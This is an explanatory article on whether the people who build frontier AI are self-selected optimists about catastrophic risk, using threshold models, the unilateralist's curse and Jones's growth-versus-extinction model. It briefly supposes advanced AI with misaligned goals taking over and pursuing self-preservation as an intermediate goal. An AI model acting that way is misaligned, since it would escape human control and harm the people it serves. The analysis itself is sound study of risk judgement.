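# Self-selection of risk-tolerant optimists into frontier AI development

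## The claim that builders of advanced AI are self-selected

A handful of companies, known in the industry as frontier labs, train the most capable general AI systems, which can write software, answer questions on almost any subject and carry out long tasks on a computer. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The people who found and lead these labs, or who do their research and engineering (builders, for short), choose this work, while some people with the same skills refuse it because they think it could end in disaster. The two groups are unlikely to think alike about the danger. The self-selection argument concludes from this that the people who decide what to build, and when to release it, are disproportionately people who judge the danger small or the gamble worth taking.

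The danger is catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), summarizes the usual argument. The argument is that engineers can in principle build a machine that far exceeds humans in the abilities relevant to taking over the world, and may do so fairly soon. Unless they also make its goals match human values, which researchers call the alignment problem, the machine may put quite different goals ahead of human welfare. Häggström grants that the timing is reasonably debatable, and many researchers dispute the rest as well.

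A person's risk estimate, informally called p(doom), is the probability they assign to catastrophe from advanced AI. These estimates are rough because most rest on intuition, and because some speakers use "doom" to mean extinction and others a civilisation-scale disaster that leaves survivors.

Risk appetite is how large a probability of catastrophe a person will accept for a given benefit, which is separate from how probable they think the catastrophe is. In an example from Häggström, a taxi is approaching a bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver and passenger can agree on the 1% and still disagree about whether to jump.

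Together, the two give each person an acceptance threshold, the highest risk estimate at which he or she would still take part. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed something close to this in 2023, which he called the "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. He would not consider a lower extinction risk reason enough to halt AI development, since other things also threaten humanity and AI might avert them. Häggström does not give his own figure, but places it far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double digits. He also points out that a 2% limit means little if each company applies it afresh to each new model, because after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent) extinction would be more likely than survival. Aaronson's parameter, however, concerns whether the world should stop AI development, and a person can think it should and still take a job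 at a lab.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Well-informed people differ in their risk estimates and in their risk appetite.
2. Taking part in building advanced AI is voluntary.
3. People who find the danger unacceptable, because their risk estimate lies above their acceptance threshold, tend to stay out.
4. So the judgement of builders, taken as a group, is not a fair sample of informed judgement.

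Even if every builder were honest and had thought carefully about the risks, the group would still lean toward optimism and risk tolerance, because more pessimistic or cautious people tend not to join it.

The reasoning predates the current labs' prominence. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, applied it to forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* models a person's forecast as the result of their knowledge of AI and of traits that have little to do with knowledge, such as general optimism. If optimists are more likely to enter the field, then experts as a group will be more optimistic than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge. "Optimism" there meant expecting human-level AI soon, not expecting it to go well, and many people who think it is close are frightened for that reason. The reasoning still applies to estimates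 of risk, but the evidence about dates does not.

Few people would dispute that informed opinion varies or that the work is voluntary. The claim depends mainly on the premise that worried people stay out, which is only a tendency and has known exceptions. Some people join a frontier lab mainly to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If enough builders are like this, builders could on average be about as worried as informed people generally, or even more worried.

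### Yudkowsky and Soares on who founds a lab

The clearest recent statement of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of the labs who believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask why anyone would build it. Under the heading "What Kind of Person Does It Take?" they suggest that the labs' leaders are the sort of people who could persuade themselves that it would be all right. They say they know that nearly all of those leaders had already heard the arguments to the contrary, because the two had spoken to many of them beforehand.

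They also look at the choices people had in 2015. Someone who said in earnest that superintelligence would probably destroy the world, and that this was intolerable, met with puzzled looks and little sympathy. Some people expected alignment to be hard in the way that launching rockets is hard, but they write that "none of them founded OpenAI".

This evidence is thin because it rests on the recollection of two participants who were on one side of the dispute. The same page also quotes a case that seems to contradict the claim. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who talked like this probably did not deeply believe it. They may well be right, but if founding a lab counts as proof that the founder was never really worried, no founder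 could count as a counterexample. Testing the claim would require a measure of belief that predates the founding and does not depend on it.

They argue only that selection favors people with a capacity for self-persuasion, which lowers their estimate of the risk without changing their appetite for it. They deny that the people in charge are especially reckless, and they think AI differs from other fields because the consequences of failure are much worse.

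And they offer selection only as "perhaps" a part of the story, alongside several rival explanations:

- Habituation to risk. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years, while AI researchers have got used to discussing double-digit chances of killing everyone. Something milder happened in anaesthesia, where death rates sat for more than two decades at over a hundred times their later level, apparently because practitioners thought of them as already low.
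- Optimism about a pet solution. A leader becomes attached to some high-level idea of why alignment will not be a problem for his company, much as the chemist Linus Pauling, twice a Nobel laureate, became attached to huge doses of vitamin C.
- Not feeling the belief. Executives can repeat the arguments, and even find them convincing in the abstract, without picturing the deaths of their own friends and children.

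By the end of the page, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that all these explanations are necessary, since people have many times taken up self-destructive projects that offered money and status while the harm was hidden in the future.

*AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay by the founder of an AI safety organisation, also describes a filter on temperament. It argues that the people most alert to catastrophic risk are sceptical, risk-averse and theoretical, and that such people seldom charm investors and launch companies. The essay labels its contents as hot takes and gives no data for this one. A commenter objected that the main examples of AI safety founders are surely the people who started Anthropic, OpenAI and arguably DeepMind. The author replied with a list of safety nonprofits and research groups instead. The claim that worried people seldom found companies therefore depends a good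 deal on whether the lab founders were worried, as they say they were.

### Selection and change after entry

Motorcyclists tend to think riding is safer than their relatives do. People who thought motorcycles were very dangerous may never have bought one, so that riders were calmer from the start. This would be a selection effect, a difference between a group and the wider population that arises from who enters the group. Alternatively, riders may have been as nervous as anybody when they bought the bike and grown calmer over many uneventful journeys. This would be change after entry, a shift in belief that comes from being in the group. Researchers can't distinguish the two by asking riders once, years later. They can by asking the same people before they buy and again afterwards, as long as they also keep track of those who have a fright and sell the bike, because their leaving makes the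 remaining riders look calmer even if nobody has changed their mind.

Psychologists make the same distinction between what they call selection and socialisation. *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States*, a study of personality change, notes that research following people over time has found both, with traits leading people into situations that then alter those traits.

We have good reason to expect both selection and change after entry in AI. Habituation, the first of Yudkowsky and Soares's rival explanations, is a change after entry. Much of what *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes as a conflict of interest also develops after entry, as researchers and executives earn their living from a technology and therefore have a motive to think well of it. A person who joined a lab with a risk estimate of 15% might hold one of 5% four years later without any selection having taken place.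 A lab would have to recruit different people to correct for selection, but this would do little to fix a problem that sets in after they arrive.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Builders are self-selected optimists" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest does not establish the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that builders are less worried about AI than the public, or than AI researchers in general. Researchers could settle this by asking a decent sample of each group the same question, with the same definition of catastrophe, and getting most of them to answer. But a gap would be hard to interpret, because builders also know more about AI than most people do, and that knowledge might raise or lower their estimates of the risk. AI Impacts had the same difficulty interpreting predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. In the collection it analysed,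 the median person working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that field. Selection would produce that pattern, but so would wishful thinking or, as AI Impacts conceded, expertise.

A stronger claim is that builders are less worried than equally informed people who stayed out. This is the claim the premises support, and testing it requires a well-chosen comparison group. People who turned down an offer from a frontier lab would be close to ideal, particularly if someone had recorded everyone's risk estimates before they decided.

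"Equally informed" is also hard to define. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. A fair comparison would therefore have to match people on familiarity with the arguments about risk as well as on technical skill. Even that could mislead, because people who are already uneasy are the most likely to read about the danger.

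Safety researchers outside the labs, the obvious comparison group for builders, are also self-selected, since most chose that career because they think the risk is high. Because the two groups lean in opposite directions, comparing them would exaggerate how far builders' views differ from informed opinion as a whole.

A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers with surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but this doesn't imply that most philosophers are. The comparison is a good one, partly because it leaves open whether selection or expertise explains the specialists' views. Believers are more likely to take up the philosophy of religion, but those who take it up also know the arguments best.

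The strongest claim is that builders' risk estimates are too low. A gap between their estimates and those of other groups cannot show this by itself, because either group could be wrong. AI Impacts notes that sorting optimists into a group does not in itself introduce bias, but that bias can arise when the group supplies most of the forecasts. This was the case in the surveys AI Impacts had collected, 80% of which targeted AI or AGI researchers.

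AI Impacts gives the small size of the selected group as a reason to attribute most of the error to it. Suppose 1,000 informed people have an average risk estimate of 20%, and 50 of them, averaging 5%, go to work at a lab. The remaining 950 then average just under 21%. If the original average was about right, the people outside are off by less than one percentage point and the builders by 15. The argument depends on that assumption, and a builder can reasonably reply that the 50 understand the technology best. A record of forecasts and their outcomes would help settle the matter. Extinction forecasts can't provide such a record, but smaller predictions might, such as how often safety measures fail or developers lose control of their models. If a group kept underestimating those, that would be some reason to distrust its estimate of extinction risk.

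### Builders who state a high risk

Several leaders of frontier labs have publicly expressed worry about AI, which counts against the idea that worried people stay out. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. He, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023. Häggström concludes that ignorance of the danger cannot explain what the labs' leaders do, and considers other reasons: a belief that someone else will build it anyway, a belief that humanity is better off if their own company gets there first, a "we can handle it" culture, and commercial incentives.

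The leaders' own accounts fit parts of that list and add to it. Elon Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that AI development was happening whether or not he took part, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Amodei, in a collection of developers' statements by AI Impacts, calls the situation "terrifying in all directions" but argues that not building AI is no option, because he doubts that civilisation would survive another century or two without it. Someone who thinks the alternative is also deadly can find even a large risk acceptable.

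Economic models can produce the same behaviour without optimistic developers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, once the market passes a critical size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff for them.

Something similar seems to be true further down the ranks. The journalist Jasmine Sun has conducted long off-the-record interviews with frontier lab researchers, and she described the motives she had come across to Qureshi in an interview recorded for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026. Some researchers are hopeful for humanity, and some think the technology is coming regardless. Others want to secure their own position before AI leaves everyone else in a permanent underclass. A few are indifferent to whether humans stay in charge, though Sun does not think this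 is common inside the labs. Her interviewees included friends and acquaintances, so her account cannot show how common each motive is. But it makes it hard to believe that everyone at a frontier lab is there because they think the work is safe. Any account of self-selection also has to explain how a man who gives catastrophe a 10 to 25 percent chance came to run such a lab.

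## How entry decisions shift the average risk estimate

Suppose everyone with the skills to work at a frontier lab has a risk estimate and takes the job only if that estimate is below their acceptance threshold. A simple statistical model then gives the difference between the average estimate of those who take the job and that of everyone else. It also partly explains how a person with a risk estimate of 10 to 25 percent could end up running a lab. The numbers in the worked example are illustrative because nobody has measured people's thresholds.

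### One threshold for everyone

The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because many estimates of the probability of catastrophe are close to zero. On an ordinary scale, 0.1% and 1% look almost identical, although the second is ten times the first. In log-odds they are about as far apart as 1% and 9%. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% has −2.20 and 5% has −2.94.

Let x be a person's risk estimate in log-odds, and assume x is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. In the example, the median estimate is 10%, so μ is −2.20, and σ is 1.7. About two-thirds of people then have estimates between 2% and 38%. These values roughly reproduce the answers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of AI researchers.

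A person enters if x is below c, the acceptance threshold in log-odds. The average among entrants is

μ − σφ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/σ.

Here z is the distance from the middle of the group to the threshold, measured in spreads. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve to the left of z, which is also the share of people who enter, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The ratio comes from averaging all the values t below z on a standard bell curve. Integrating tφ(t) up to z gives −φ(z), and dividing by Φ(z) gives the average.

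With an entry threshold of 5%, z is −0.44 and Φ(z) is 0.33, so a third of the group enters. φ(z) is 0.36, so the ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 1.10. Multiplying this ratio by σ puts the entrants' average log-odds 1.87 below the whole group's, at −4.06, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. The average for the people who stay out, also taken in log-odds, corresponds to 22%.

| Acceptance threshold | Share who enter | Average estimate of entrants | Average estimate of those who stay out |
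|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 8% | 0.5% | 13% |
| 5% for everyone | 33% | 1.7% | 22% |
| 20% for everyone | 68% | 4.4% | 43% |
| Varies around 5% (τ = 1.7) | 38% | 3.2% | 19% |

A fairly weak filter can noticeably lower the entrants' average risk estimate. A threshold of 20%, twice the median estimate, excludes only the most worried third of the group, yet the entrants' average is less than half the median.

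These averages were calculated in log-odds and then converted back into probabilities. Averaging the probabilities directly gives higher figures, 18% for the whole group and 2.2% for entrants under the 5% threshold, because a few very worried people then count for more. The entrants' average is lower than the whole group's by a factor of about six using log-odds and about eight using probabilities.

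### Thresholds that differ between people

People differ in their risk appetite and in how much good they expect from AI, so they will not all have the same threshold. Suppose that thresholds also follow a bell curve in log-odds, with mean c and spread τ, and that a person's threshold has nothing to do with his or her risk estimate. The average among entrants becomes

μ − (σ²/√(σ²+τ²))φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (c − μ)/√(σ²+τ²).

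Entry now depends on the gap between a person's risk estimate and their threshold. Both vary, so the gap has a larger spread than the estimates alone, and this spread, √(σ²+τ²), replaces σ in z. Some people enter because their estimate is low and others because their threshold is high, so only a fraction of the selection, σ²/(σ²+τ²), acts on the estimates.

If τ is also 1.7, the fraction is one half. About 38% of the group enters, with an average estimate of 3.2% instead of 1.7%. The other half of the selection is on thresholds, which average 15% among entrants and 5% in the whole group. Entrants are therefore both more optimistic and more tolerant of risk than the people who stay out.

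About one entrant in five now has a risk estimate above 10%, and about one in seven has one between 10% and 25%. A uniform 5% threshold would have kept all of them out. Strong selection is therefore compatible with a lab leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, and with many worried employees. This makes individual examples very weak evidence against selection. To test the claim, researchers would need to know how common such people are among builders and among those who stayed out.

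The more thresholds vary, the less we can infer about a person's risk estimate from their decision to enter. When τ is three times σ, entrants' risk estimates average 6.4%, not far from the median of the whole group.

The assumption that thresholds are unrelated to estimates may well be false, since fear of a careless rival can raise both. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the entrants' average estimate rises from 3.2% to 4.2%. If the correlation multiplied by τ is larger than σ, thresholds rise faster than estimates and the selection reverses, so entrants are on average more worried than the group they came from.

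*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two players, both of whom would suffer if the technology caused a catastrophe. When a player trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the smaller the prize it needs to move first. The players who most fear catastrophe and their rival's weaker precautions then have the most reason to race. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption about trust, but a founder could easily satisfy that assumption, because most people who start a company to build something safely believe they would be safer than the competition.

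### The unilateralist's curse

The average risk estimate is informative when many people share in a decision, but when one person can make the decision alone, the lowest estimate matters more. If ten people each draw an independent estimate from the group in the example, the lowest averages about 0.8%. (The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, which in log-odds is −2.20 − 1.54 × 1.7 = −4.81.) If all ten estimates are already below the 5% threshold, the lowest averages about 0.3%.

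*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses decisions of this kind, drawing on what economists call the winner's curse. When companies bid for an oil field, each makes a rough estimate of its value, and the one with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. The unilateralist's curse is the counterpart for people trying to do good. When any one of several actors can take a step that affects everybody, the one who takes it tends to be whoever most overrates its value.

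Their model has N actors who are considering the same initiative, with a true value V that none of them knows. Each actor sees V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the result is positive. If F is the probability that an error falls below a given size, the chance that one actor wrongly goes ahead with a harmful initiative is p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of the N does so is

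P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an initiative has a value of −1 and actors' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor goes ahead 16% of the time. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten, and it approaches certainty as the number grows. The same arithmetic applies to the risk estimates in the example. If each of ten actors would launch a project only with a risk estimate below 5%, the chance that at least one does is 98%. Lowering everyone's threshold to 1% reduces this only to 56%.

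Everyone in the model is unselfish and equally likely to err in either direction, so the harm comes entirely from letting the most favourable judgement decide. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority verdict of a large group tends to be right if its members err independently and each is somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Adding people makes the most extreme judgement more extreme, even while it improves the average.

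Their examples include Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so before him, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a less clear case. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

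*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents its result as a formal version of the curse, but the mechanism is different. Its racers move because they fear the ruin a rival could cause, whereas Austin imported his rabbits because he thought they could do little harm. Both mechanisms could operate among frontier labs at once, and they would call for different remedies, since better information about the danger might stop someone like Austin but would spur on a frightened racer.

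The curse does damage only when the initiative is bad. If building advanced AI is good on balance, having many actors who can start makes it more likely that somebody will, and over-cautious people do no harm by standing aside. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that history is full of such cases, citing people like Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman who acted well against the prevailing opinion of their day. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognised progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them. They suggest two explanations, that people remember successes better than failures, and that past societies suppressed independent action so heavily that a tendency in the other direction was useful. A commenter on the post replied that the pattern could hold until it suddenly didn't, because a new technology might do irreversible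 damage. This seems a strong reply when the catastrophe is human extinction, since a long run of beneficial mavericks would not make up for a single failure.

### Overrating the option one has chosen

A similar effect arises when one person chooses among several options. Suppose a researcher compares five ways to make an AI system safe, each with a true 50% chance of working. Her estimates are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best to her will usually be one she has overrated. On average she will give it a 62% chance, which is 12 points too high, even though she isn't biased toward any plan.

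The economist Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, derived this for rational people with differing priors, meaning different beliefs before they see any evidence. People who pick the action that seems most likely to succeed are more likely to pick one whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. In this model, the same mechanism also leads people to expect to outperform others, overestimate their control over the outcome, and credit their own choices for their successes but blame outside causes for their failures.

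That last habit affects what builders learn from an accident. If a lab's staff blame a safety failure on bad luck or somebody else's mistake, they have no reason to revise their risk estimates. Van den Steen (2002), in an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, argued that these biases hinder learning. More evidence may not help much either. Van den Steen (2010), in *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, described how people who try to weigh information correctly give too much weight to sources whose precision they overestimate. They end up too sure of the resulting estimate, and their overconfidence tends to grow as data accumulate.

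In the four laboratory studies of *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova found that students and managers behaved as if unaware that they were more likely to have overestimated an option if they had chosen it. The tasks included estimating house prices and the scores of job candidates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*. In this theory the overestimate exists before the choice, whereas in motivated reasoning people talk themselves into liking what they have already chosen. A new employee could likewise arrive at an AI lab already too optimistic, before the salary or the company culture has had any effect.

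People could later check the quantities in the experiments, but they cannot check an estimate of extinction risk in the same way. People who never find out that the options they favoured were worse than they expected have less chance to learn to correct for this. The effect could therefore be larger for AI than for house prices, though the experiments do not establish this.

A choice can be right even when the expectation behind it is inflated. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* gives the example of a manager who sensibly launches the product with the highest forecast sales. Demand will probably fall short of her forecast, and the plans she bases on it will be inaccurate. A person could likewise be right to join a frontier lab while underestimating the risk, and then spend too little on safety once there.

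### When selection implies error

The gap in the threshold model counts as error on the builders' part only under certain conditions.

Selection makes entrants underestimate risk only if the disagreement about risk is at least partly error. Some of it may come from people defining "doom" differently. If half of the variance in the answers came from definitions and half from independent errors, only half of the entrants' drop in log-odds would be error. If low estimates come from expertise, the threshold selects the best-informed people, and those who stay out are mistaken.

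In its analysis of forecasts by AI experts, AI Impacts also expected selection to distort a forecast only to the extent that the forecast rests on personal judgement rather than an explicit procedure that others can verify. Two engineers who calculate the load on a beam by the same method will get the same answer whatever their temperaments. No such method exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe, so at present this limit does little to prevent selection from distorting builders' estimates.

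The shift also requires that people's risk estimates affect whether they enter. A programmer who joins a lab for the pay, or because her friends work there, may never have compared her estimate with any threshold. If two-thirds of entrants made no such comparison and the rest applied the 5% threshold, the entrants' average in the example would be 5.6% instead of 1.7%. The selection effect is probably stronger for founders than for junior staff. A founder in 2015 had to care a lot about advanced AI to start a company devoted to it, while a software engineer in 2026 might see a frontier lab as one of several well-paid employers.

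Finally, entrants must fail to correct for this selection effect. An entrant who knows that people who enter the field tend to have low risk estimates can raise her own before acting on it.

Even when all these conditions hold, the whole group's average could be wrong. If the true figure were 1%, entrants at 1.7% would be close to it, and people outside, at 22%, would be far too worried. Averaging over more people does not cancel errors that everybody shares, and the threshold model offers no way to detect them.

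### How entrants could correct for it

An entrant could treat her own estimate as one among many. Say she puts the risk at 2%, would join only if it were below 5%, and learns that the median estimate among equally informed people is 10%. If she gives her own judgement and the group's equal weight in log-odds, she gets 4.5% and can still join, but if she gives her own only a third of the weight, she gets 5.9% and should stay out. The right weight for her own judgement depends on how much better informed she is than the others, and most people probably set it too high.

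She also has to ask the right people. If she asks her future colleagues, she will hear an average of 1.7%, because the people who would have said 22% do not work at the lab. Bostrom and colleagues noticed the same problem with one of their own remedies, a majority vote among everyone able to carry out an initiative. Some people lack that ability only because they judged the initiative a bad idea and stopped developing the means, so leaving them out skews the vote toward those who continued. A vote among frontier labs on whether to continue would have the same flaw, and so would a discussion among one lab's staff, however open.

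A stricter threshold is another possible correction. In auctions, rational bidders offer less than their own estimate because they know that winning is a sign that they have guessed too high. An actor who could launch a project alone can reason similarly: her decision makes a difference only if everybody else declines, and in that case she is probably the one who is wrong. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how cautious actors should be in a simple case, where the true values of possible initiatives average zero and both the values and the errors have a spread of 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

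*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post, emphasises that the curse depends on actors failing to reason like this. It accepts the original result but objects to the common belief that the curse affects any group of well-meaning people who act separately. The objection is correct, and Bostrom and colleagues had already made much of the same argument, but they doubted whether people can reason this way. The calculation assumes that each actor knows how many others there are and how reliable they are, and that the others use the same strategy. A founder who suspects that her rivals make no allowance for the curse may see little point in doing so herself.

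### When the curse does not apply

Sharing evidence can help, because actors who see the same data may come to agree, although disagreements often persist after a full briefing. Actors can also keep their own estimates but follow a common rule when deciding what to do. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced agreed guidelines.

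Almost any rule that gives the decision to one body would remove the group's tendency to act too often. Bostrom and colleagues show that even letting the tallest person decide would work, because height is unrelated to optimism. In the worked example, if ten actors had to decide by majority, the deciding estimate would be close to the median of 10%, compared with an average of 0.8% for the most optimistic of the ten. If all ten had to agree, the most worried of them would decide, with an average estimate of about 60%. Giving everyone a veto would therefore reverse the curse and block many good projects.

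How far the curse applies to AI therefore depends on what one actor can do alone. An ordinary employee of a frontier lab can't release a model, so her low risk estimate matters mainly because it lowers the average estimate inside the company. A lab's leaders can release one if their investors pay for it and no government stops them.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepted the theory but argued that institutions often take care of the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. A single city could perhaps afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the air, but it probably wouldn't do so if the rest of the world objected. He thought the curse mattered most for rare and extreme risks, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future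 AI, unlike the AI of 2016, fit all three descriptions. He also thought large technology companies had more reason than small ones to allow for the curse, because they can release a product to a huge number of people at once, and governments are unlikely to take away a popular product.

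## Low risk estimates and high risk appetite as separate routes into AI building

The calculations above took acceptance thresholds as given. A person's threshold depends on how much they expect to gain if advanced AI goes well and how bad they think a catastrophe would be. Someone can therefore join a frontier lab because they think the danger is small, or because they think it is large and accept it. Other people join for reasons that such a threshold doesn't capture.

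### Deriving the acceptance threshold

Suppose that advanced AI will exist only if one particular person takes part. Let G be the gain if all goes well and L the loss in a catastrophe, both compared with a world without advanced AI, and let p be the person's risk estimate. Taking part has an expected value of

(1 − p)G − pL,

which is positive when p is below G/(G + L). That fraction is the acceptance threshold. A person who thinks the loss would be 19 times as large as the gain has a threshold of 1/20, or 5%. If the loss is only two and a third times the gain, the threshold is 30%.

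G and L cover whatever the person values, such as the welfare of strangers, scientific curiosity, getting rich, or living much longer. They also depend on how quickly the satisfaction from each further improvement in life shrinks. If a woman with a comfortable income would get little from having ten times as much, G is small for her even if she expects AI to make everyone ten times richer. In standard economic theory, this diminishing satisfaction is the same as risk aversion, because a person who gets less from each extra dollar will turn down an even bet to win or lose the same amount.

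### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculated how far risk aversion moves the threshold. He assumes an AI that raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. A society that uses it for T years multiplies its consumption by e^(0.1T) and survives with probability e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the algebra by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that the society chooses only T.

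One more year brings extra growth g but adds a risk δ of losing everything. It is worth having as long as

δv(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here u(c) is the utility of consuming c each year, and u′(c) is the extra utility from consuming slightly more. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the society should continue until v reaches 10.

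How long that takes depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with a coefficient, γ. At γ = 1, a person would be indifferent to a 50-50 bet that would either double or halve their consumption. At γ = 2, they would risk losing at most a third of it for the same chance of doubling it, and at γ = 3, about a quarter.

At γ = 1, the value of life rises only slowly as people get richer, so the society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and takes a one-in-three risk of extinction. At γ = 2, it stops after four and a half years, with a 57% gain in consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, however, the society should never start the AI, even at γ = 1, because v is already above 5.

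Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, and his fuller model does without them. Society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and everyone dies immediately with probability δ. If U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with AI that goes well, adoption is worthwhile when δ is below

1 − U₀/U₁.

This is the acceptance threshold in another form. Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, so a catastrophe loses U₀ and success gains U₁ − U₀, and putting these into G/(G + L) gives his cut-off exactly. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The working paper gives these cut-offs:

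| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Raising risk aversion (γ) from 1.01 to 2 cuts the risk worth accepting for 10% growth by a factor of seven. Above γ = 1, utility has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption adds little to what people in a rich country already have. This ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives in the same way, because people would be risking years of life to gain more of them.

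A person can therefore have a high threshold without having a high risk appetite. A cautious person (γ = 3) who expects AI to halve death rates should accept a risk of 26.5%, over five times as much as a less cautious person (γ = 2) who expects only faster growth. Selection could fill the labs with people who are optimistic about AI's benefits but have ordinary attitudes to risk and ordinary fears about safety.

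Because life is worth more to people who consume more, the rich should accept less risk for further growth. For someone with γ = 2 who consumes ten times the American average, Jones's formula gives a cut-off of about 0.5% instead of 4.9%. Halving the death rate would still raise the cut-off to about 25%. If a wealthy founder accepts a double-digit risk, the prospect of more money is a poor explanation unless he is unusually tolerant of risk. He may be hoping for a longer life or for something the model leaves out, such as fame.

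Jones has suggested that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more tolerant of risk than the average person, and so more willing to take these gambles. He said this in *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow. He raised the same possibility alongside the one-in-three result in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), slides for a talk. Both remarks are conjectures, since his model does not include entrepreneurs and he did not measure anyone's risk aversion.

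The cut-offs also depend on what the model counts. Jones treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider the extinction risk worse, and adopting their view could lower the cut-offs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that the paper ignores most of what a long future could contain and therefore overvalues options that risk extinction. But giving the future more weight can move Jones's cut-offs in either direction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, a lower discount rate reduces the cut-off from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

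### A four-group example

Suppose the people who could work at a frontier lab have risk estimates of either 2% or 20% and thresholds of either 5% or 30%, with all four combinations equally common.

| Risk estimate | Acceptance threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | Joins |
| 2% | 30% | Joins |
| 20% | 5% | Stays out |
| 20% | 30% | Joins |

Only people who are both worried and cautious stay out. Entrants' average risk estimate is 8%, compared with 11% in the whole pool, and their average threshold is about 22%, compared with 17.5%.

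A third of the entrants still put the risk at 20%, compared with half of the whole pool. A journalist who interviewed the entrants would hear a lot of alarm and might conclude that worried people are not staying out, even though half of the worried people in the pool are. As in the bell-curve model, a builder's high stated estimate doesn't rule out selection.

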